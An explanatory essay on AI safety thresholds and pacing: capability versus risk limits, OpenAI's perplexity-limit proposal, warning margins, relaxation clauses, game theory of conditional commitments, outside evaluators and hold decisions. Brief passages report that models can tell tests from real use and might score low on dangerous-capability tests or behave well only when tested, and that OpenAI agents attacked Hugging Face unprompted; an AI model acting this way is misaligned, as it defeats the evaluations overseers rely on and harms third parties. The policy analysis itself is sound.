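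Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are in theory the ideal basis for a decision, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this use. A fixed limit stops a company from changing how much risk it accepts when a model is ready, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly on the capability thresholds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that companies publish. He finds them revealing, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

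Anthropic's Dario Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. In a November 2026 essay, he proposed that a qualified agency set the thresholds and that the law block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for the thresholds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research. He supports giving the government power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

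Those judgement calls have become harder as models have improved. A Frontier Model Forum technical report on capability assessments lists validity as a key consideration, meaning that a test must accurately measure the capability it is meant to assess. Two developments have undermined validity.

Tests have saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. Developers mostly use tests of dangerous capabilities, such as questions about biology, to rule danger out. Once a model answers nearly all the questions, the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that the model is safe, but the high score isn't evidence that it is dangerous either. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model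 had crossed the threshold. None of them thought that it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Models can also often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by giving models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could bias decisions towards release, either by scoring low on a dangerous capability, so that a hold trigger fails to fire, or by behaving well in a test of whether safeguards work, so that a hold ends too early.

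So a company may have no test that can settle whether its model is over the line. Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. A trigger can state in advance how to count an unclear result. Saturated tests then lead to a hold if the model counts as over the line until someone shows otherwise, and to a release if it counts as under. A framework that doesn't specify this leaves the most important decision to whoever is in charge.

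### Incidents

An incident trigger is useful as a backstop because it doesn't depend on a test to predict harm, but it is a bad way to discover a rare catastrophe. If something goes wrong in 3 percent of a model's long tasks, there is still about a 5 percent chance of seeing no problems in 100 tasks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model with a flaw that causes disaster once in a million tasks would go much longer without an incident.

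The response also affects what people report. If an incident stops an expensive training run, employees have a reason to call it a glitch. A company that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than a careless one, so it will set off its own trigger more often. Automatic logs and outside investigators reduce this problem. A trigger that counts near misses also reduces it, because it lets the company act before anyone gets hurt.

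### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a measure that doesn't depend on any particular skill. He regards pretraining as the source of a model's general intelligence, which later training and prompting draw out for particular uses. He therefore thinks developers should track how well the pretrained model predicts the next token, its basic task. They could then agree on limits based partly on that score.

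Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After each part of the sentence, one looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and each p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or about 2.9. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

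OpenAI computes its figures on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives Pachocki's values and converts each value L into e⁻ᴸ, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
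|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

The average probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems. A limit on this scale would have to specify the second decimal place, so small measurement errors would matter. Pachocki also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. He extrapolated his range of 0.68 to 0.70 from past surprises, and he does not claim to know what a model in that range could do.

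He proposes a hold trigger. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could start producing many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for AI-assisted work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. But PYMNTS reports that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

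The measure's best feature is that it allows early warning. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss on the company's internal code from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. If such forecasts still work, a developer could learn before paying for a planned run that it will cross the limit. A capability test can't provide this warning because it needs a model to test.

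Pachocki concedes four problems, and outsiders have added to most of them.

Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies because developers use different test data and train on different mixtures. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this one of its main objections. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens is a partial remedy. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested this in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in another thezvi post. Microsoft had already compared a model directly with one of OpenAI's, because it uses OpenAI's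 tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that third parties can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the test set is internal code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all frontier companies.

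**Distance from real tasks.** Low perplexity on code means a model predicts code well, which is not harmful in itself. O'Shei argues that perplexity can't show what an AI agent will do with access to real systems, and would instead test task completion and safety behaviour in isolated environments. Raschka is more impressed by how well perplexity still correlates with the performance people perceive. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but asks how much of it comes from everything improving over time. If most of it does, limiting improvements in perplexity might not limit the abilities people fear.

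**Progress after pretraining.** Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. This seems the most serious objection to a perplexity limit, since one set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

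Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach 0, and nobody knows the floor, the lowest score possible. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 achieves 38 percent of the remaining possible improvement (0.06 of 0.16). If the floor is 0.30, the same move achieves only 13 percent. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to large leaps in intelligence, so the steps between successive limits might have to shrink by an unknown amount.

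Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once. It would be harder to judge a company that changed its tokens, or trained its models to predict several tokens at a time, because it might have a good technical reason for doing so.

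Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies, while waiting, could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. If the limit were later relaxed, or someone broke it, a company could apply all of these methods at once and return to something near the original trend. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a temporary delay provides more time and companies could improve the standard later. They would prefer that it also restrict the build-up of unused methods.

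Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in an essay OpenAI published on 30 November. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommend using it alongside other evaluations. Because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, the requirements for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models.

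*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists what the proposal lacks: where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026). The proposal also needs rival companies to accept a common limit.

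Perplexity is also a poor fit for the essay's aim of limiting AI relative to people, because it has no useful human reference point. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but someone would still have to decide by other means how far ahead of people a model scoring 0.70 is.

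For now, perplexity looks more useful as an additional condition than as a replacement for capability tests. A forecast that a run will cross 0.70 could require a developer to prepare new tests and monitors before the run starts. The developer would still have to test the finished model, since a high perplexity score doesn't rule out dangerous skills that the model acquired later.

### How far below the danger the line should stand

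Whatever the measure, a line set at the dangerous level triggers action too late, because developers test only at intervals and safeguards take time to build. In the worst case, a company's best model crosses the line the day after a test, and nobody finds out until the next test.

Let T be the time between tests, B the time it takes to build the safeguards, and d the time in which capability doubles. By the time the safeguards are ready, capability may have grown by a factor of 2 raised to the power (T + B)/d. The line therefore has to stand at this fraction of the dangerous level:

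2^(−(T + B)/d)

Suppose the company tests every three months and takes six months to build safeguards, so it needs nine months of warning. The line then belongs at 41 percent of the dangerous level (2^(−9/7)) if capability doubles every seven months, and at 21 percent (2^(−9/4)) if it doubles every four. There is some evidence for both rates. In March 2025, METR found that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months over six years, and noted that the most recent doublings had taken closer to four months.

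Suppose the company set its line at 41 percent of the dangerous level when capability was doubling every seven months, and progress then sped up to a doubling every four. Capability would climb from the line to the dangerous level in 4 × 9/7, or about 5.1 months. The safeguards could still take nine months to arrive, which would make them nearly four months late. By then the company's best model would have almost twice the dangerous level of capability. Testing more often would not be enough to solve this, because even if the company tested at the moment of crossing, six months of building would end almost a month too late.

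| Tests every | Safeguards take | Line if capability doubles every 7 months | Line if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 41% | 21% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 50% | 30% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 55% | 35% |
| 3 months | No time: already built | 74% | 59% |

The last row shows how much a company gains by building safeguards before it needs them. Weak tests, by contrast, force the company to set a lower line. If a test reveals only 70 percent of what a model can do, the 21 percent line has to drop to about 15 percent.

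If a company sets its line at 21 percent of the dangerous level of capability, and capability turns out to double every seven months, models will reach the line almost 16 months before they become dangerous. Holding back harmless models for that long would be expensive, and the company would face strong pressure to abandon the hold. It makes more sense for the low line to trigger work on safeguards, and for a higher line to trigger a hold only if those safeguards aren't ready.

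The company could also define the line by time instead of level, promising to start building safeguards once its models are within nine months of the dangerous level at the current rate of progress. If progress speeds up, the line automatically moves to a lower level of capability. But this gives more power to whoever estimates the rate, and a manager under pressure could choose the slower estimate. The company should therefore specify the data and the formula in its promise, or have an outsider make the estimate.

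All of these percentages assume a scale on which "twice as capable" means something, and many scales don't work that way. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50 percent better at maths than someone who scores 4. Task length in hours does allow ratios, but a model that can work twice as long may not be twice as dangerous. Log-perplexity is harder still to use, because nobody has identified a dangerous level from which to count back. The calculation is most reliable for checking whether the company has the nine months of warning it needs.

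### The Bank of England's 7 percent

Central banks have also tied promises to a number that moved faster than they expected. In August 2013, with its interest rate at 0.5 percent and unemployment at 7.8 percent, the Bank of England said it would not raise the rate at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. It wanted households and businesses to spend without fearing an early rise. The promise would lapse if the Bank expected inflation of 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months, if people no longer expected inflation to stay near the Bank's target, or if low rates threatened financial stability.

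The Bank forecast that unemployment would take about three years to fall to 7 percent. By February 2014 the latest figure was already 7.1 percent, and the Bank replaced the guidance with a broader assessment of spare capacity in the economy. Unemployment was down to 6.9 percent in figures published that April. Employers had hired far more people than the Bank expected while productivity hardly grew, so unemployment fell quickly without the economy strengthening as much as such a fall would normally suggest. The Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017.

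The early arrival did less damage than it might have because the Bank had insisted from the start that 7 percent was a threshold and not a trigger. A trigger would have raised rates automatically in 2014, when the Bank thought the economy still needed support. Reaching the threshold meant only that its committee would consider raising them. The drawback of this flexibility was that people who had planned around the number learned little from it about what would happen next.

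In the terms used for AI, the Bank had a hold trigger that ended in discretion. It promised not to raise rates while unemployment was above 7 percent, except under its escape clauses, but remained free to decide once unemployment fell below that level. A developer could do the same with a poorly understood measure like perplexity by promising not to train past 0.70 without a full review, while leaving the result of the review open. The developer would avoid being stuck with a bad threshold, but this brings back the risk that managers will yield to pressure during the review.

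The Bank's threshold was also wrong in the direction that is easier to correct. Everyone could see that it had been reached early, and the committee reconsidered. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have been reached too late, and years of progress would have passed without a review, however much discretion the company had kept to hold one. A developer can guard against this by committing to review the measure every six months, even if no model has crossed the line.

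## Making the trigger depend on what rivals do

A company that holds back a dangerous model can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. As GovAI summarises the argument, catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If one company slowed down to build safeguards and the others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible companies would take the lead. Anthropic added that it would then lose its ability to do safety research.

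The argument is strongest when the rival's model has the same dangerous ability and no working safeguards. Anyone who wants help with a weapon can then use the rival's model, so the hold prevents very little. The argument is weaker when the rival has partial safeguards. Suppose a determined user has a 20 percent chance of getting past the rival's safeguards and the same chance of getting past the company's. If the two attempts are independent, releasing the company's model raises the user's chance of succeeding at least once from 20 to 36 percent (1 − 0.8²).

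A trigger can account for rivals in three ways. The company can promise to hold whatever they do. It can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold only if other named companies hold too. Or it can promise to hold but add a relaxation clause, which lets it relax the promise if a rival releases. The last two differ when nobody knows what rivals are doing. A company with a relaxation clause keeps holding until it learns that a rival has gone ahead, whereas a company with a conditional commitment is free to proceed until the others join.

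### The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a relaxation clause. It applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on three conditions:

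- OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also has no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves its own. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group, which considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's release could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without any public announcement by OpenAI. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, so anyone relying on the clause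 may want to check for a later version.

Anthropic's policy used to have a relaxation clause too, in a footnote. GovAI quotes the original version, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

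The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its current ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security, whatever its competitors do. This promise covers models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stronger measures for the industry, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, but will adopt them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

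Whether Anthropic pauses depends on both risk and its position in the race. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic used to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks, but no longer does so if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. If it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that rivals already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors, must approve the report arguing this. The separate appendix on competitors remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026.

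| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, second version | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Current safeguards |
| What can change it | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures | Other companies adopt stronger measures, or Anthropic has a clear lead |
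| Direction of change | Down | Down | Up |
| Main limit | Safeguards stay above the rival's | Anthropic presses for regulation | ASL-3 protections stay in place |

If a company has to hold only when it has a clear lead, neither of two closely matched companies has to hold. Yet a close race is when both are most tempted to cut corners. The condition would be more useful if it also covered companies that are roughly level, provided that each could see the other holding.

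Anthropic's policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at comparable cost.

### A game between two companies

A simple game shows when a conditional commitment can work. Companies A and B each choose to hold or proceed. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

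| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A's choice has no effect on B's, A does better by proceeding. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B is in the same position, so both proceed and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held. If A promises to hold whatever B does, B can proceed and get 4, while A gets 0.

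Suppose instead that each promises to hold for as long as the other does, and to proceed if it catches the other cheating. Let p be the chance that a breach is detected. A company that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if the other company finds out and proceeds as well, so its expected payoff is

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p.

Keeping the promise is worth 3, and cheating is no better than that if 4 − 3p is at most 3. This holds when p is at least one third, so fairly poor monitoring would be enough.

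That result assumes the other company detects the breach before the cheat gains anything. If detection comes after a fraction f of the race, the cheat gains at the higher rate until then, and the condition becomes p(1 − f) ≥ 1/3. If detection comes halfway through, p must be at least two thirds. If it comes more than two thirds of the way through, even certain detection is not enough.

False alarms also raise the required chance of detection. Suppose a company that is holding has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly accused, after which both companies proceed. Keeping the promise is then worth only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the chance of detecting a real breach must be at least 40 percent.

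The payoff from proceeding alone matters even more. If it were 10 instead of 4, the probability of detection would have to be at least 78 percent (7/9). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and a leader who believes this will find almost any promise hard to keep.

Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. Suppose both companies think that proceeding alone risks losing control of the AI, making it worth only 2. Each then prefers to hold while the other holds, even without a threat of punishment. Each still wants assurance that the other will hold, because holding alone is worth 0. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that models a race between two players and calls this situation "Trust". In another situation, "Subversion", the leader pauses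 while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting the laggard's supply of chips doesn't end it.

The same promises that make restraint stable also allow a race, because if both companies are already proceeding, neither gains by stopping first. A conditional commitment therefore needs a way to begin, such as a date on which everyone starts holding back or an outsider who declares that enough companies have signed.

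### How two relaxation clauses loosen each other

Suppose companies A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's and score their safeguards out of 100. If each could score the other's safeguards accurately, the requirement to stay more protective would keep them from repeatedly undercutting each other, because the company with the weaker safeguards could not use the clause to lower them further. But companies can't see all of each other's safeguards. Suppose each underestimates the other's score by 10 points and keeps its own score 1 point above that estimate.

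B rushes a launch with its safeguards at 90. A thinks B's safeguards are at 80 and relaxes its own to 81. B thinks A's are at 71 and relaxes its own to 72, and A then goes down to 63. Each move lowers the safeguards by another 9 points, while each company sincerely believes it is the more careful one.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this if the company measures each change against the risk at the time. An increase of 2 percent might not seem meaningful, but ten of them compound to 22 percent. A better clause would measure every change against the risk on a fixed date. It would also ignore any release a rival made under its own relaxation clause, require an outsider to compare the safeguards, and restore the original level of safeguards once the rival improved its own.

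Another weakness, according to GovAI, is that a company has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk, even when that's false, if the argument would let it proceed without breaking its promise to pause.

### A third developer that nobody knows about

Two companies can monitor each other perfectly and still doubt that holding is worthwhile, because someone else may be ahead of them in secret. Let u be the chance that an unknown third developer is proceeding. Suppose that, if it is, a company that holds gets 0 and a company that proceeds gets 1. Keeping the promise is then worth 3(1 − u), and breaking it is worth (1 − u)(4 − 3p) + u. Restraint is stable only if

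p ≥ 1/(3(1 − u)).

With no third developer, the required chance of detection is again one third. If there is a 25 percent chance of a third developer, the two companies need a 44 percent chance of detecting each other's breaches. If there is a 50 percent chance, they need 67 percent. If the chance of a third developer is above two thirds, no amount of monitoring is enough. A is less likely to hold if it believes there may be a third developer, or believes that B thinks so, even if none exists.

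But including every developer in the promise makes it harder to keep. If ten other companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. A conditional commitment is therefore easier to keep if it names only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to matter. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier, which would make the list short. The list would still need a rule for adding companies that catch up.

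OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" a rival's release before its clause applies, so a rumour about another developer can't trigger it. But this also means OpenAI might keep holding back while a real competitor goes ahead in secret.

### What outside evaluators can see

Companies can see their rivals' public releases, but not their training runs or how they use models internally, which limits what a promise based on releases can achieve. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research is unlikely to slow. If he is right, companies could all keep a promise about releases while still racing in private.

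On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a way to make companies' private conduct visible. He was worried mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training.

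Amodei's first step was for each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

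Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic then gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

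Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers, which led experts to question how independent the reviewers can be. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks the access falls short of the original promise because companies have intellectual property to protect.

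A conditional commitment also requires information to pass between companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic treats details about training and computing power as trade secrets, and the METR team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions protect Anthropic, but a rival would most want to know the size and timing of training runs before agreeing to hold back.

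Evaluators might get around this by publishing only a verdict. If METR had staff inside both companies, each team could report every month whether its company was keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing the company's training methods. In the game, the teams would need to catch a breach only about one time in three, provided they caught it early and rarely raised false alarms. The limit could be set on a shared measure, such as the perplexity score OpenAI proposed.

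### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. A company that publishes its own conditions takes less legal risk than one that negotiates them with rivals, but its conditions are less likely to be compatible with theirs.

Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. According to The New Indian Express, he wanted an antitrust waiver. Lawyers evidently took the problem seriously, since Law360 published Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, in November.

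Some critics think it is good that antitrust law stands in the way. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would protect Anthropic from newer companies that can't afford the regulatory burden. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that letting evaluators in is a credible signal because Anthropic has to spend money and give up secrecy and freedom. It contrasts this with limits on everyone's progress, which also bind competitors, so an established company might want them for commercial reasons.

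The cartel objection affects what a government should permit, though it doesn't show that a joint hold would be harmful. A waiver could cover agreements on safety tests and on when to hold a dangerous model, but not on prices or customers. It could also expire unless the government renewed it.

Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier companies would be more effective than voluntary pacing, because regulation would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. But he expects laws to take time, so he wants companies to set standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

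### The employees' letter and international limits

Employees had raised the problem before their chief executives did. In July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had over 1,000 signatories according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were asking for the means to slow down later, which is easier to support than an immediate pause because it leaves the decision open.

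Amodei's third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express prefers the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. By that standard, a first agreement on AI should cover only what each side can check.

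Neither government welcomed the September proposal. Trump refused to slow down, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers, according to Alberto. The US has, however, taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could support a conditional commitment by reducing false alarms, though neither side would use it to report its own breach of a secret limit.

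### Whether conditional promises excuse everyone

The reply to Anthropic's argument is that if every company waits for the others to hold back, none will. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi, Mowshowitz says the main change in the 2026 policy is that Anthropic dropped its promise not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the promise. But people had relied on it, and he argues that breaking it made later coordination harder among companies and with governments. GovAI adds that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would have less effect.

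People also disagree about how much a company loses by holding alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi includes the remark that "you can't do safety from second place" in a critic's list of charges against Anthropic. Amodei takes a less absolute view in his November essay, writing that a company that isn't the leader can still pull others towards better practices, though with less force. Anthropic has also shown that it can tolerate a short delay, by postponing its next pretraining run on its own. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay would be six weeks or more.

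A six-week hold is much easier to bear than an indefinite one, so the argument about rivals gets stronger the longer a hold lasts. A company's trigger could therefore commit it to hold for a fixed period whatever others do, and make any extension depend on what named rivals do. The company would also keep a minimum level of safeguards regardless of its rivals' conduct. The fixed period would give evaluators time to confirm what the rivals were doing, and the company would not have to trust its rivals indefinitely.

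A company that blames competition for its refusal to stop can show that it means this by promising to stop if all the relevant developers do. It would not have to do anything until then. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on those terms. Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, but he also points to AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. Those last two reasons would remain even if every rival agreed to stop.

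## Specifying what happens when a line is crossed

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model still has to specify whether it will stop all work on the model or only some, who decides to stop, who can reverse that decision, and what would allow work to resume. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 had to work out many of these details with a powerful new model waiting for release.

### Halting, restricting and reviewing

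A full halt stops all work on a model. Outsiders with access can check it easily, because any continuing training run breaks it. But it is expensive, and it may stop the safety work that the company needs to do before the halt can end. A partial restriction stops some activities, or lets them continue only under tighter safeguards. It costs less, but somebody has to judge which activities are acceptable. A duty to review only requires people to look at the evidence and decide, so the danger continues in the meantime unless the rule also imposes a temporary hold.

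The best response depends on how likely it is that the model really is dangerous. Suppose that carrying on with a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. A full halt costs 10 whether or not the model is dangerous, while a partial restriction costs 3 and prevents 80 percent of the harm. If q is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- Carry on: 100q
- Restrict: 3 + 20q
- Halt: 10

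Restricting is better than carrying on once q is above 3.75 percent, and halting is better than restricting once q is above 35 percent. A company could therefore write a two-step trigger that imposes restrictions as soon as it can't rule the capability out and halts work once the capability looks fairly likely. These figures are illustrative, and the second depends heavily on how well the restriction works. If the restriction prevented only half the harm, the threshold for halting would fall to 14 percent. Managers who want to keep working have a reason to overrate their restrictions, so it would help to have an outsider estimate how much harm the restrictions prevent.

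### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections it had never applied to a model before. Evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

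Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was over its threshold, as it had been able to do with earlier models, though it had not established that the model was over it. It switched on the protections provisionally while it kept testing. They combined stronger security for the model's weights with filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about weapons of mass destruction.

This partial restriction had fairly small drawbacks because the safeguards were ready when the model was. If the alarm proved false, Anthropic would have blocked some harmless questions and spent more than it needed to on security. A company whose only response is an expensive halt will want much stronger evidence before it acts, and its tests may not be able to supply it.

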